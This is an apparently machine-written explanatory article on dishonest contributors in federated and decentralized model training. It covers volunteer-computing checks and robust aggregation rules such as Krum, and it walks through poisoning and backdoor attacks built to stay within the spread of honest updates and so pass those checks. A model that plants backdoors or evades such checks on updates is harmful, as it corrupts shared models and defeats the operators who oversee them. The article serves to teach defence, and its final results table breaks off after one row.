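# Untrusted participants in federated and decentralized model training

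## How many parties can train one model, and what a dishonest one can do

Most machine-learning models are trained on computers that one owner controls. In federated and decentralized training, many parties, such as hospitals, phone users, universities or strangers with a spare graphics card, each compute part of one training run on their own machines and send the results over a network. The operator is whoever designs and runs the effort. A contributor is a party that computes part of the run on machines outside the operator's control (papers also use client, worker, peer, node and miner). An update is anything a contributor sends in to change the shared model. The operator sees the update but not the machine that produced it, so the contributor may have skipped the work, run it on faulty hardware or altered the result on purpose.

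*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025), a paper on AI governance, distinguishes large cloud companies, which can now spread one training run over several of their own data centres, from communities that train models over the public internet. A company that owns every machine has to deal with breakdowns, but not with untrusted participants. Dishonest contributors are a problem for community runs and for federated learning.

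### One training step with three contributors

A model is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training compares the model's outputs on some examples with the right answers and expresses the error as a single number, the loss. The gradient gives, for each weight, how fast the loss would rise or fall if that weight increased. A training step moves each weight slightly in the opposite direction to its gradient by subtracting the gradient times a small factor, the learning rate.

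In a simple example, three contributors train a model with one weight, currently 5. The best weight for Ana's data is 1, for Ben's 3 and for Chloe's 2. Each contributor's loss is half the squared distance from their best weight, so the gradient is the distance itself, which is 4 for Ana, 2 for Ben and 3 for Chloe. The operator averages these to 3 and, with a learning rate of 0.1, moves the weight from 5 to 4.7. The average loss falls from 4.83 to 3.98. After enough repetitions, the weight settles at 2, where the average loss is lowest.

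Now suppose Chloe is dishonest. She could send 0 without calculating anything. The average drops to 2, the weight moves to 4.8, and the model still improves, so an operator who watches only the loss would notice nothing. She could also move the weight to a value she chooses, such as 9. That takes an average of −40, so she sends −126. The sum is then 4 + 2 − 126 = −120, a third of that is −40, and the weight moves to 9, which raises the average loss to 24.83. Plain averaging puts no limit on what one contributor can do, and even with a hundred contributors Chloe could do the same by sending a larger negative number.

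Home internet connections are too slow for contributors to exchange updates after every step. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) estimates that training a model with 671 billion weights that way would take about 5,000 years at a typical upload speed of 60 megabits a second. Contributors therefore take many steps alone and then send a pseudo-gradient, the difference between the shared weights and their own copy after those steps. If Ana takes two steps alone and her weight goes from 5 to 4.6 to 4.24, her pseudo-gradient is 0.76. The contributors' pseudo-gradients are then averaged, and the average is subtracted from the shared weights, which completes one round. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026), a report on a language model that strangers trained over the internet, uses 30 local steps per round. With fewer exchanges, the operator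 also sees less of the work.

### What a contributor holds, sees and sends

Federated learning is used when data cannot or should not be moved. *Democratizing LLM Training with the Edge* (Luo, Cai and colleagues, 2026) defines it by organizational boundaries, in which the data stay with their several owners, who exchange model updates instead. *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* (Jimenez-Gutierrez, Falkouskaya and colleagues, 2025) describes the most common scheme. A server sends each contributor a copy of the current model, the contributors train it on their own records and return their changes, and the server averages these and sends out a new copy. Each contributor therefore sees the whole model every round, but normally not what the others send. The operator never sees the data, so it cannot check an update by repeating the training. Honest updates also differ because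 contributors hold different data, as a children's hospital and a cancer clinic do, and Jimenez-Gutierrez and colleagues warn that attackers can exploit this variation.

Decentralized data-parallel training pools computing power instead of private data. The training text is usually public, and each contributor holds the whole model, trains on an assigned portion of the text and sends a pseudo-gradient. In Covenant-72B, the contributors compressed their pseudo-gradients more than 146-fold and uploaded them to online storage that every participant could find. A contributor in such a run sees the weights, the data and everyone else's updates, which makes copying easy, but the operator also has the data and can test the updates it receives. Each Covenant contributor needed at least eight Nvidia B200 processors. In *Orion-100B*, Cruz estimates that these cost about $50 an hour and says almost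 no one can join on those terms. Cruz's company, Macrocosmos, builds a competing system, but the hardware requirement also appears in the Covenant report.

That competing system uses pipeline-parallel training, which splits the model into stages, each a consecutive group of layers on one machine. The machine with the first stage processes a batch of text and passes its intermediate results, called activations, to a machine with the next stage, and so on to the end. Gradients then travel back along the same path. Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Agora*, describe one such run, Pluralis-8B, with seven stages, each copied across several machines that average a small part of their weights from time to time. A contributor sees the weights of its own stage and the activations and gradients that pass through it, sends on its own activations and gradients, and shares weights with the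 machines that hold the same stage. It never holds the full model. A consumer graphics card is enough to take part. The drawback is that a false activation affects the computation of every later stage, and checking whether one contributor's output helped requires the rest of the pipeline.

In some runs, outsiders have a narrower task. In INTELLECT-2, a reinforcement-learning run by the company Prime Intellect, most of the distributed work was generating reasoning text, which separate training nodes used to compute the updates.

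### Four questions about an attacker

A threat model is a defender's set of assumptions about an attacker. For shared training, it must cover the attacker's goal, how many contributors they control, what they can see, and whether they take part once or throughout. A defence that works under one set of assumptions can fail under another.

Many dishonest contributors want only the reward, so they free-ride, which means collecting credit or payment without doing the assigned work, as Chloe did when she sent 0. A more careful free-rider copies someone else's update. If Chloe sends Ben's 2 as her own, the weight moves to 4.73, almost exactly where honest work would have put it. Sabotage is harder to hide because it raises the loss, and the operator can return to a saved copy of the model. Backdoors are the hardest of the three to detect. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that a model shows only when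 a chosen trigger, such as an odd phrase, appears in its input, and ordinary tests don't contain the trigger. Researchers measure a backdoor by its attack success rate, the share of triggered inputs on which the model does what the attacker wanted. An attacker can plant one by training normally on doctored examples (data poisoning) or by tampering with the update itself (model poisoning). Chloe's −126 is a crude form of model poisoning, and the model-replacement attack on federated learning uses the same arithmetic to plant a backdoor.

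Researchers call a contributor Byzantine if it may send anything, through fault or malice, possibly in coordination with others. Mathematical guarantees, such as the one for a rule named Krum, usually hold only while Byzantine contributors stay below some share of the total. How many contributors that share represents depends on the size of the run. Clark counts about 20 contributors to Covenant-72B in the newsletter issue *ImportAI 449*, so a single one made up about 5 percent. Among a million phones, 5 percent is 50,000 devices. The count can also be false, because one party can register many identities, called Sybil identities, on a network. Where these are free to register, a guarantee that relies on a limited share of attackers gives no protection.

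An attacker who relies on brute force needs only a rough estimate of the other participants' gradients. If Chloe had guessed that Ana's gradient was 4 when it was really 3, her −126 would have put the weight at 9.03 instead of 9. Staying unnoticed takes much more knowledge, because the attacker has to know the normal range to send an update within it. In a data-parallel run with public updates, she can look it up. If the operator has published the software, she can also read the rule used to check her update.

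An attacker who controls a few phones may get only one chance, because a server usually picks only some devices each round. Later honest rounds then tend to pull the model back. For example, three honest contributors would bring the weight from 9 back down towards 2. An attacker who takes part in every round can be patient and keep sending smaller updates. Suppose Chloe always trains as if her best value were 8 instead of 2. When the weight is at 5, she sends −3, which is smaller in size than Ana's 4, yet plain averaging moves the weight to 4 and keeps it there.

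### Where a defence can act

The operator can guard against dishonest contributors at admission. In a whitelisted run, the operator approves each contributor. In a permissionless run, anyone who meets published technical requirements may join, though the operator may still do some screening. In Pluralis-8B, for example, a service called the Authorizer verified each machine's software package before letting it in. The operator can also require a stake, a deposit that is confiscated (slashed) if the contributor is proven to have cheated. Admission rules make Sybil identities harder to create, but they don't ensure that contributors stay honest after joining.

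Checking the work itself is more direct but takes computing power. Replication means giving the same task to several contributors and comparing results. But honest machines produce slightly different numbers for the same computation, and this nondeterminism makes a test for exact equality useless. Scoring updates takes less computing power than replication. Lidin and colleagues use a validator, a party that scores contributors' work and so influences what the run accepts and pays for. Each round, for only some of the contributors, the validator measures the loss on a small batch of text before and after applying the contributor's update. In the one-weight example, this exposes Chloe's 0, which leaves the loss unchanged, and her −126 and −3, which raise it. The copied 2 passes because it lowers the loss. A backdoor could also pass if the batch contains no trigger.

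The remaining defense is robust aggregation, which is any rule for combining updates that limits the harm a minority of bad ones can do. One simple rule cuts every update larger than the median size down to that size, and Covenant-72B similarly scaled its pseudo-gradients by the median. Under the simple rule, Chloe's −126 counts as −4, and the weight moves to 4.93, still in the right direction but at less than a quarter of the honest speed. Against the patient Chloe, the rule removes about half the damage, since the weight settles at 3, compared with 4 under plain averaging and 2 with honest work. The rule does nothing about free-riding, because an update of 0 is never larger than the median size.

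### The size of open runs

In 2024, Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters (weights), using only approved contributors. By March 2026, a training run that anyone could join had produced Covenant-72B, which has 72 billion. The table compares these with other runs over the internet. A token is a word or part of a word.

| Run | Parameters | Training tokens | Each contributor held | Who could join |
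|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | the whole model | approved contributors |
| Consilience | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | the whole model | approved contributors |
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | the whole model | anyone with the hardware |
| Pluralis-8B | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | one of 7 stages | anyone with the hardware |
| Orion-100B | 100 billion | 1.1 billion | one of 16 stages | no outsiders |

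Orion-100B is the largest by parameters, but it was a two-day trial on 48 processors that Macrocosmos provisioned itself. Size is also a poor guide to quality. The branch of the Bittensor blockchain network that produced Covenant-72B later ran a contest in which contributors submitted whole models and the best one replaced the previous winner. According to Dendrite Holdings' *Teutonic-I 10B*, the winner has 8.6 billion parameters but scores 75.3 percent on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, against 67.1 percent for Covenant-72B.

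Epoch AI estimated in December 2025 that the largest completed training runs over the internet had used about 1,000 times less computation than frontier models such as xAI's Grok 4. Internet runs had been growing about 20-fold a year and frontier training 5-fold. The gap would close in five and a half years if both trends held, but Epoch AI doubts that decentralized projects can gather that much hardware this decade. The gap to some leading models may be smaller. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) relays a statement by Anthropic that its frontier models mostly used no more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. That limit is roughly 200 times the computation used for Covenant-72B, which took about 5 × 10^23 operations by the usual rule of six per parameter per token. Vladimir Nesov points out in a reply that the largest Claude models could have used more than 10^26, since the statement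 covers only most of the models.

The gap matters to regulators because many proposals for monitoring AI development assume that serious training happens in a few large, visible data centres. How fast the gap closes depends partly on whether strangers can be trusted with the work. Epoch AI lists trust among the extra difficulties of training over the internet and expects that it will not stop large runs, but its supporting note covers unreliable machines but not hostile ones. In June 2025 Macrocosmos opened a 15-billion-parameter pipeline run to anyone, and by Cruz's account it "fell over almost immediately" from overload and attacks. The company went back to a model a tenth of that size for most of the following year and has postponed open entry to a later stage of the Orion project.

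## Volunteer computing: how SETI@home and BOINC dealt with false results

Scientists relied on strangers' computers years before anyone used them to train models. SETI@home, which started at the University of California, Berkeley, in May 1999, searched radio-telescope recordings for signals from other civilizations. Volunteers installed a program that fetched a piece of recording from a central server, analysed it in the background and sent back the results. The number of volunteers soon passed a million, according to *A brief history of BOINC* (2022) by SETI@home co-founder David Anderson.

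Volunteers got no money, but the project's website ranked them by how much work they had done, and Zandonella (2001) reported in New Scientist that some cheated to appear among the top performers. The New York Times also covered the cheating in Biersdorfer's *The Search for E.T. Yields Earthly Cheats* (2001), published a week after the project signed up its three-millionth user.

The server had no control over the machines that sent it results, so a volunteer could invent a result without analysing anything, or alter the program to do this automatically. Checksums, short codes that reveal whether a file has changed, did not prevent this. Luis Sarmenta, in *Studying Sabotage-Tolerance Mechanisms through Web-based Parallel Parametric Analysis and Monte Carlo Simulation*, points out that a saboteur can take the program apart and work out how to attach a valid checksum to bad data.

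Some volunteers rewrote SETI@home's software to run faster on their own processors, and the project later adopted many of these versions. But bugs in a faster version, deliberate cheating and overheating hardware could all produce wrong results, so the project needed a check that worked regardless of anyone's motives.

### Two copies of every task

In 2005 SETI@home moved to BOINC, a platform that Anderson's team had built so that any science project could use volunteers' computers. According to *SETI@home* (2025), the project's paper on its data processing, the main reason was to update the analysis without asking volunteers to reinstall anything. BOINC also had a standard way to check results, which Anderson describes in detail in *BOINC* (2019).

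The server sends each task to two computers, which BOINC calls hosts, belonging to different volunteers. A program called a validator compares the two results. (The word has a different meaning in training runs.) If the results agree, the server accepts one of them as correct. If they differ, it sends a third copy and continues until enough results agree (the quorum) or the task reaches a limit and fails. It also replaces any copy that misses its deadline.

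Comparing volunteers' answers works badly for questions that nearly always have the same answer. Most large numbers are not prime, for example, so a volunteer who answers "not prime" every time will usually match an honest partner. Anderson's remedy is to make the program also output some intermediate results, which a cheat can't guess.

Honest hosts can also disagree, because processors and mathematical libraries round numbers differently. For many programs the differences stay small, and the project can set how large a difference the validator accepts. In molecular simulations, tiny rounding differences grow until two correct runs give very different results. For these, BOINC groups hosts by operating system and processor maker, or more finely by processor model, so that hosts in the same group compute identical results. Once one host has received a task, BOINC sends the other copies only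 to hosts in the same group.

### Credit for confirmed work

BOINC rewards volunteers with credit, which estimates how many arithmetic operations they have performed. Tasks vary in size, so counting tasks would be unfair, but measuring the work gives volunteers another way to cheat. In BOINC's general method, the credit a host claims depends on how long the task ran and how fast the processor is, and the volunteer's own machine reports both numbers.

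The server grants credit only for results that pass validation, so an invented result normally earns none. A host can also claim too much credit for real work, so BOINC combines the claims of all the hosts that did the same task and grants each the same amount. In one case from *DDDT Single Redundancy Change* (Sekerob and knreed, 2008), a discussion on the forum of IBM's World Community Grid, two hosts claimed 116.3 and 96.5 credits for the same task, and both received the simple average, 106.4.

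One false value can skew a plain average here, just as it can with model updates. If the first host had claimed 10,000, both hosts would have received about 5,048. The later system in Anderson's paper gives outlying claims less weight and adjusts each claim using the host's past record.

Credit eventually became worth money to some people because outsiders built a cryptocurrency, Gridcoin, on it. In his history, Anderson says he originally introduced replication to stop "credit cheating", and that his team later found ways to replicate less.

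### Checking reliable hosts less often

Running every job twice halves the useful output, but volunteer projects could accept this because the computing cost them so little. Anderson estimates that a project with a budget of about $100,000 a year gets computing that would cost $42 million on Amazon's cloud, so even at half the output it pays about 1/210 of Amazon's price.

Most hosts are honest and work properly, so checking all of them equally wastes effort. BOINC's adaptive replication counts how many results in a row have passed validation for each host and program version. Once the count passes a threshold, the server sends only some of that host's tasks to a second host, and the chance of a second copy falls towards zero as the count grows. According to Anderson, this requires close to one copy per task instead of at least two.

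World Community Grid's figures from August 2008 are roughly consistent with this. In its search for dengue drugs, the average number of results per task fell from about 2.2 to 1.228 after the change. About 0.067 of the 1.228 were errors and invalid results, and the rest were valid. The project completed about 80 percent more tasks, and the staff judged that confidence in the results was essentially the same. Earlier in the thread, knreed, a member of the technical staff, had reported that 88.5 percent of tasks were going to hosts with a good enough record to work alone.

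The staff did not want to lower the figure further. Cutting it to 1.0 would have increased scientific output by at most 23 percent, and they expected a much larger loss of confidence. Sekerob, a volunteer, argued that another of the grid's projects should not use the method at all. That project was building a reference database from 90 million images, and no laboratory test would catch a mistake later.

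Checks on a single result can also reject correct results from honest volunteers. World Community Grid had a test that rejected some results outright. Volunteers noticed that a second host's answer agreed with a rejected one, and the staff found that the test was sometimes wrong. They changed it to send out a second copy of the task instead of rejecting the result.

A more serious weakness is that a host can behave well until the server trusts it and then start cheating. If the server checks one in a hundred of a trusted host's tasks, the host gets 99 false results accepted, on average, before a check catches it. Because the host must first do a lot of honest work, false results stay a small share of its total. Anderson's claim that the error rate stays low even with malicious volunteers is about that share, so it offers little reassurance if a single false result can do great harm.

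### When one host in ten is lying

Replication relies on wrong results differing from each other. Two faulty processors will almost never make the same mistake, but colluding hosts can send the same false answer. They don't have to communicate if they all run an altered program that gives the same false output for the same input.

Suppose 10 percent of hosts collude and the server picks two at random for each task. The chance that both collude is 0.1 × 0.1, so about 1 percent of tasks get two matching false results, which the server accepts. In another 18 percent, one colluder is paired with one honest host. The server then sends out a third copy, and one time in ten it goes to another colluder, so the two colluders outvote the honest host. That adds 1.8 percent, so the server accepts false results for about 2.8 percent of tasks.

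Requiring more matching results lowers the error rate but increases the computation per task. Sarmenta gives the error rate as roughly (c × f)^m, where f is the share of saboteurs, m is the number of matching results and c is a number between 1.7 and 4. With three matching results instead of two, the error rate in the example falls to about 0.9 percent, but each task takes 3.3 copies on average.

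Grouping similar hosts makes collusion easier. If all the colluders use the same kind of computer, and that kind makes up a quarter of all hosts, the colluders are 40 percent of their group. A colluder's partner always comes from that group, so the share of tasks where the first two hosts both return false results rises from 1 percent to 4 percent.

The rule against sending two copies to one volunteer also depends on the operator being able to tell volunteers apart. BOINC matches accounts across projects by email address, and anyone can open another email account. Researchers later looked for ways to identify colluders. In simulations, Silaghi and co-authors found that their method could be quite effective as long as honest hosts formed a majority.

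### Secret checks

*Sabotage-Tolerance Mechanisms for Volunteer Computing Systems*, a 2001 conference paper by Sarmenta, proposes spot-checking, which takes less computation than voting. The server occasionally gives a host a task whose answer it already knows or can verify, and the host can't tell which tasks these are. If the host gets one wrong, the server discards everything that host has submitted, has other hosts redo the work and, if possible, bans it.

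If one task in ten is a secret check, a host that always cheats has a 0.9 probability of going undetected on each task. Its probability of going undetected through 50 tasks is 0.9^50, or about 0.5 percent. The checks increase the total computation by only about 11 percent.

A saboteur can do better by lying less often. If it lies on one task in five, its chance of being caught on any given task is 2 percent. It then has about a 36 percent chance of getting through 50 tasks uncaught, with about ten lies among its answers. That rate of lying is close to the best it can choose. Sarmenta's formula for the worst case gives an error rate of about 0.8 percent when 10 percent of hosts are saboteurs.

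The checks hardly help if a banned cheat can register again under a new name. Its best plan is then to send one false result, leave and re-register, and nine out of ten of those results get through.

Spot-checking and replication work better together because the checks remove most of the dishonest hosts before the voting. The table compares the methods, assuming in each case that 10 percent of hosts collude and each host gets 50 tasks.

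| Method | Copies computed per task | False results accepted |
|---|---|---|
| No check | 1 | 10% |
| Two matching results | 2.2 | 2.8% |
| Three matching results | 3.3 | 0.9% |
| One secret check in ten, cheats banned | 1.1 to 1.2 | up to 0.8% |
| One secret check in ten, cheats return under new names | 1.1 | about 9% |
| Secret checks with bans, and two matching results | about 2.3 | up to about 0.1% |

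Sarmenta also developed a way to decide how much checking each task needs. The server estimates the probability that a result is correct, which Sarmenta calls its credibility, from how many hosts agree on it and how many secret checks those hosts have passed. If the credibility is below a chosen threshold, the server sends the task to another host. A result from a host that has passed many checks may need no second copy, while one from a new host may need several.

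Sarmenta simulated this with 200 hosts and ten batches of 10,000 tasks, repeating each simulation 100 times. With 20 percent saboteurs and a target of one error in a million, voting alone would have needed more than 32 times the basic amount of computing, while the credibility method needed about 3 times. The simulated saboteurs lied at random at a fixed rate, so the results don't cover a host that behaves well until the server trusts it and then lies.

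### Planting answers in a search

SETI@home could send each recording to several volunteers, but this would be expensive for a company that paid for every hour of computing. In *Uncheatable Distributed Computations* (2001), Philippe Golle and Ilya Mironov designed checks for this commercial setting, where participants have a reason to claim pay for work they skipped.

A search for a secret key illustrates their idea. The operator has the scrambled output that the right key would produce, and each participant tries a different set of keys and checks whether any of them produces it. Almost every honest participant will find nothing, so a cheat can report "nothing" without trying any keys and collect the fee.

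To prevent this, the operator secretly picks a few keys from each participant's share, computes their outputs and adds them to the list of outputs to look for. The participant must report every key that matches an output on the list, and can't tell the planted outputs from the real one. With ten planted keys, someone who tries only half of the assigned keys finds all ten with probability 0.5^10, about 0.1 percent. Someone who skips a tenth of the work passes 35 percent of the time, but loses the fee about two times in three to save a tenth of the effort.

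The operator also has to hide how many keys it planted, because a participant who knew there were ten could stop after finding the tenth. Anderson, who at the time also worked for a commercial computing company, told New Scientist that the scheme could be useful to firms that couldn't afford to send out every task several times.

The method takes the operator little computation only because planted answers are quick to make. The operator computes ten outputs, while the participant has to try perhaps a million keys. In SETI@home, the operator would have to do the whole analysis of a piece of recording to know the correct result.

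### What changes when the task is training a model

Training runs can also save computation by checking only a random sample of the work. In Covenant-72B, the validator scored only some of the contributors each round. As in volunteer computing, bans are less effective when banned participants can easily return under new identities. A SETI@home cheat lost only credit, but a training run that requires deposits can take some or all of the cheat's money.

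Replication is much harder to transfer to model training, because a task in volunteer computing has one right answer, within rounding. In the one-weight example, Ana's gradient was 4 and Ben's was 2, and both were honest, so the operator can't detect cheating by comparing them. For a fair comparison, two contributors need the same starting weights, the same data in the same order and the same random choices, and the work is done twice. Verde, a later system for checking training, builds on this kind of repeated work. It isn't possible in federated learning, since Ben must never see Ana's data. Rounding differences are also a problem, because they can grow over many training steps, much as they do in a molecular simulation.

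Volunteer tasks are also independent of each other. If the server catches a cheat after 50 tasks, it has other hosts redo those 50 and nothing else changes. Suppose instead that Chloe is one of 20 contributors to a training run, cheats from the start, and is caught after 50 rounds. She sent 50 of the 1,000 updates, but from the second round on, everyone else computed theirs from weights that already included hers. To remove her influence completely, the operator has to go back to the starting weights and repeat all 50 rounds, so Sarmenta's method of throwing out a cheat's past work takes far more computation in training.

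BOINC projects can check a host with any task they have already solved, however old. The operator of a training run cannot build up a stock of known answers in this way, because the correct update depends on the current weights. An answer from round 12 is useless in round 13. Each secret check therefore requires a fresh computation, which has to finish quickly if the operator wants to reject a bad update before the next round begins. Some BOINC tasks have deadlines of several weeks, which leaves plenty of time for another host to repeat the work.

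In training, an operator that has the data can test an update's effect on the loss with far less computing than it takes to produce the update. SETI@home had no such quick check, although Anderson notes that some physical simulations do, since a project can test whether the result conserves energy.

The biggest difference is how much harm a false result can do. If 2.8 percent of SETI@home's results are false, the rest are unaffected. In a training run that uses plain averaging, one false update can ruin the whole model, as Chloe's −126 did, and every later round starts from the damaged model.

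## Byzantine gradient descent: Krum and other rules for combining updates

A false update affects every later round of training, so the operator has to limit the harm when combining updates. Much of the research on robust aggregation goes back to Krum, a rule that Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Machine Learning with Adversaries*. They assumed that attackers know the rule, see every honest update before sending their own, and work together. They also assumed, in the operator's favor, that the central server is reliable and that all honest contributors draw their examples from the same pool, so honest updates differ only by chance.

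### Why a weighted average fails

Chloe's −126 moved a plain average, which gives every contributor an equal share. Giving some contributors a smaller share doesn't help. *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (2017), an earlier version of the paper, contains a short proof of this.

Suppose four honest contributors send 0.9, 1.0, 1.0 and 1.1, and a fifth, Byzantine contributor wants the combined update to be −5. With equal shares of 0.2, the attacker sends −29. If the operator cuts the attacker's share to 0.04 and raises the others to 0.24, the honest part of the result is 0.96 and the attacker sends −149. In general, if the honest part is T, the attacker's share is s and the target is U, the attacker can produce exactly U by sending (U − T)/s. Only a share of zero prevents this, and the operator would have to know who the attacker is to assign it.

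### Krum

The operator could also stop averaging and adopt a single update, the one closest to all the others. To find it, the operator adds up the squared distances from each update to every other one and takes the update with the smallest total. (For a model with many weights, the squared distance between two updates is the sum of the squared differences over all the weights.)

Blanchard and colleagues show that choosing the update with the smallest total squared distance to the others works against one attacker but fails against two. Suppose five honest contributors send 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.0 and 1.1. One attacker sends 100, which the operator won't choose but which raises the average. The second attacker sends 17.5, exactly the average of all seven updates. The average of a set of numbers always has the smallest total squared distance to them, so the operator adopts 17.5.

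The weakness is that far-off updates count towards the totals. The operator could avoid this by checking every group that leaves out as many updates as there are suspected attackers, and choosing the one whose updates are closest together. With 100 contributors and 10 suspected attackers, there are about 17 trillion groups to check in every round.

Krum gets a similar effect with much less computation. Let n be the number of contributors and f the largest number of Byzantine contributors the operator wants to withstand. For each update, the operator finds the n − f − 2 other updates nearest to it and adds up the squared distances to them. This sum is the update's score, and the operator adopts the update with the lowest score. The name comes from a Bulgarian khan who attacked the Byzantine Empire.

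If the updates are 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1 and 100, and f is 1, each update's score covers its two nearest neighbours. The scores are 0.02 for 0.9 and for 1.1, 0.01 for each 1.0, and about 19,600 for 100, so Krum adopts 1.0. In the seven-contributor example, f is 2 and each score covers three neighbours. The accomplice's update of 17.5 scores about 813, compared with 0.01 for an update of 1.0.

Krum requires n to be greater than 2f + 2, so withstanding two attackers takes at least seven contributors. Under that condition, each update's score includes its distances to more than f neighbours, at least one of which must be honest. Krum can still select a Byzantine update, but only if it is close to honest ones.

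Blanchard and colleagues proved that the update Krum chooses points, on average, in a direction that lowers the loss, provided that honest updates don't scatter too widely. With 20 contributors, 4 of them Byzantine, their formula requires the typical distance between an honest update and the true gradient to be less than about a tenth of the gradient's length. Contributors can halve the scatter by using four times as many examples. But the gradient shrinks as the model approaches its best weights, so the condition fails near the end of training.

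Krum also discards every update except the one it selects. A reviewer for NeurIPS, the conference that published the Krum paper, noted that without attackers Krum lagged far behind simple averaging, and that it showed an advantage only once a third of the contributors were Byzantine. The reviewer called that "an extremely high failure rate" and questioned whether anyone needed the method.

### The median and the trimmed mean

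In *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018) studied two rules that combine contributors' updates separately for each weight of the model. The coordinate-wise median takes the middle value. The coordinate-wise trimmed mean drops a fixed share of the highest values and the same share of the lowest, then averages the rest.

For the updates 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1 and 100, the plain mean is 20.8 and the median is 1.0. The trimmed mean drops the highest and lowest values and averages the remaining 1.0, 1.0 and 1.1 to get 1.03. This is slightly high because trimming removes an honest 0.9 along with the 100.

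Yin and colleagues tested both rules on MNIST, a set of 60,000 training images of handwritten digits, which they divided among simulated contributors. The Byzantine contributors trained on wrong labels, with every 0 marked as a 9, every 1 as an 8 and so on, but did not try to exploit the rules. In one test, with ten contributors training a small neural network, a single bad one cut accuracy from 94.3 to 77.3 percent under plain averaging. The median kept it at 87.4 percent and the trimmed mean at 90.7. In another test, with a simpler model and 40 contributors, two of them bad, the median did slightly better than the trimmed mean.

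With the trimmed mean, the operator needs an upper limit on the share of attackers to decide how much to trim. The median needs no such estimate, but its guarantee is weaker when each contributor has few examples.

Yin and colleagues also worked out how small the error in the final weights can get. If there are n contributors with k examples each, and a share α of the contributors are Byzantine, the error is at best roughly α/√k + 1/√(nk), ignoring constant factors. The first term is the error the attackers add, and the second is the ordinary error of learning from limited data. With 100 contributors, 10,000 examples each and 10 percent attackers, both terms are 0.001. With 10,000 contributors and the same share of attackers, the second term falls to 0.0001 but the first stays at 0.001, so recruiting more contributors eventually stops helping unless the share of attackers also falls.

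### Attacks that stay inside the honest spread

A formula that leaves out constant factors is little help in predicting how a real model will perform. Fang, Cao and colleagues (2019) made this objection in *Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning*, and showed how much harm attackers could do while the guarantees still held.

The rules above all look for updates that lie far from the rest. *A Little Is Enough* (Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg, 2019) describes an attack that moves many weights by a small amount each. Suppose attackers control 24 of 50 contributors and all send the same value for some weight. That value becomes the median if just two honest contributors send something more extreme. Baruch and colleagues assume that honest values follow a bell curve, on which about 4 percent of values lie more than 1.75 standard deviations (the usual measure of spread)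 above the average. They therefore have the attackers send a value 1.75 standard deviations from the honest average. This distance is a little optimistic, because 4 percent of the 26 honest contributors is only about one. Moving about 1.4 standard deviations would leave two honest values further out on average.

The effect of such a move depends on the size of the honest average relative to the spread. In the five-update example, the honest average is 1.0 and the standard deviation is 0.07, so the attackers could push the result down to 0.88, which would slow training slightly. But for many weights in a neural network, the chance differences between contributors are larger than the average. If the honest average is 0.05 and the standard deviation is 0.1, the attackers send 0.05 − 0.175 = −0.125, and the weight moves the wrong way.

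Krum can also select the same update. Suppose honest updates scatter independently around their average in many thousands of weights. The squared distance between two honest updates is then about 2 per weight, measured in squared standard deviations, because both scatter. A false update that shifts the honest average by z standard deviations in every weight is at a squared distance of only 1 + z² per weight from each honest one. When z is less than 1, the false update is closer to the honest updates than they are to each other. Sending identical copies also helps the attackers, because the copies are at distance zero from each other. If 10 of 50 contributors send the same false update, Krum scores each copy by its distances to the 9 other copies and 29 honest updates, and under these assumptions it selects a copy for any z up to about 1.27.

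An attacker can also try to get past Krum by putting all the change into one weight. Suppose a model has a million weights and honest updates have a standard deviation of 0.001 in each. Two honest updates are then about 1.41 apart. An attacker who sends the honest average with 1.0 added to a single weight is also about 1.41 from each honest update, but has changed that weight by 1,000 standard deviations. Bulyan, a later rule, defends against this by using Krum to select a set of updates and then applying a trimmed mean to each weight. It requires attackers to be less than about a quarter of the contributors, and Baruch and colleagues got past it too.

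Earlier attacks assumed that attackers could see everyone's data. Baruch and colleagues instead estimated the average and spread of honest updates from the data of the contributors they controlled, which is possible when everyone's data comes from the same pool. By controlling 20 percent of contributors, they cut the accuracy of a model trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, by 50 percent. They also planted backdoors in CIFAR-10 and MNIST models without reducing ordinary accuracy.

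Fang and colleagues tailored their attack to the operator's rule for combining updates. In each round, the attackers work out where the shared model would move without them and look for the updates that push the combined result furthest in the opposite direction. The attack raised the error rate of a neural network trained on MNIST with Krum from 0.11 to 0.75. Training on falsified data had much less effect on the robust rules. The strongest version of the attack needs every honest contributor's data, which federated learning keeps private, and Fang and colleagues present it as an upper limit on the threat. They also tested a weaker attacker who knows only the data on the devices it controls.

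Because Krum adopts one whole update, a successful attack is especially damaging. In *Analyzing Federated Learning through an Adversarial Lens* (2018), an attacker tried to plant a specific error while keeping the model accurate otherwise. Krum selected the attacker's update in 34 of 40 rounds, and the model became so inaccurate that the attack was no longer hidden.

*Manipulating the Byzantine* (Shejwalkar and Houmansadr, 2021) put such attacks into a general framework. *Divergence-Based Adaptive Aggregation for Byzantine Robust Federated Learning* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes two of them. In the Min-Max attack, the attackers choose a harmful direction and move their update as far along it as they can without making it the most distant in the group. The Min-Sum attack instead limits the update's total distance from all honest updates, which is stricter and makes the false update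 look more ordinary.

### Attackers who never communicate

These attacks usually require the attackers to share information and send matching updates. Among a million phones, that would require a hidden network of perhaps 200,000 infected devices, which is expensive to run and easy to notice. In *XFED*, Mouri, Ridowan and Adnan (2026) asked whether infected devices could attack as effectively without any contact with each other. They imagine malware that spreads through apps or software updates and alters what each phone sends to the server.

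Each infected phone first trains honestly, then shifts its update in the opposite direction to the training step. It has no access to other phones' updates, but it receives the shared model every round. After enough rounds, the distance the shared model moves between rounds becomes similar to the distance between honest updates, so the phone uses these past movements to estimate how far it can shift its update without standing out.

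Mouri and colleagues compared their attack with older ones. The table gives their results for CIFAR-10 with 50 contributors, 20 percent of them malicious. The first column of figures is the percentage accuracy without an attack, and the rest are percentage points lost. FLTrust, in the last row, uses trusted data on the server, and MultiKrum averages several of the updates with the lowest Krum scores.

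| Rule | No attack | A Little Is Enough | Fang and colleagues | Min-Max | XFED |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 86.5 | −38.9 | −72.2 | −22.1 | −76.5 |
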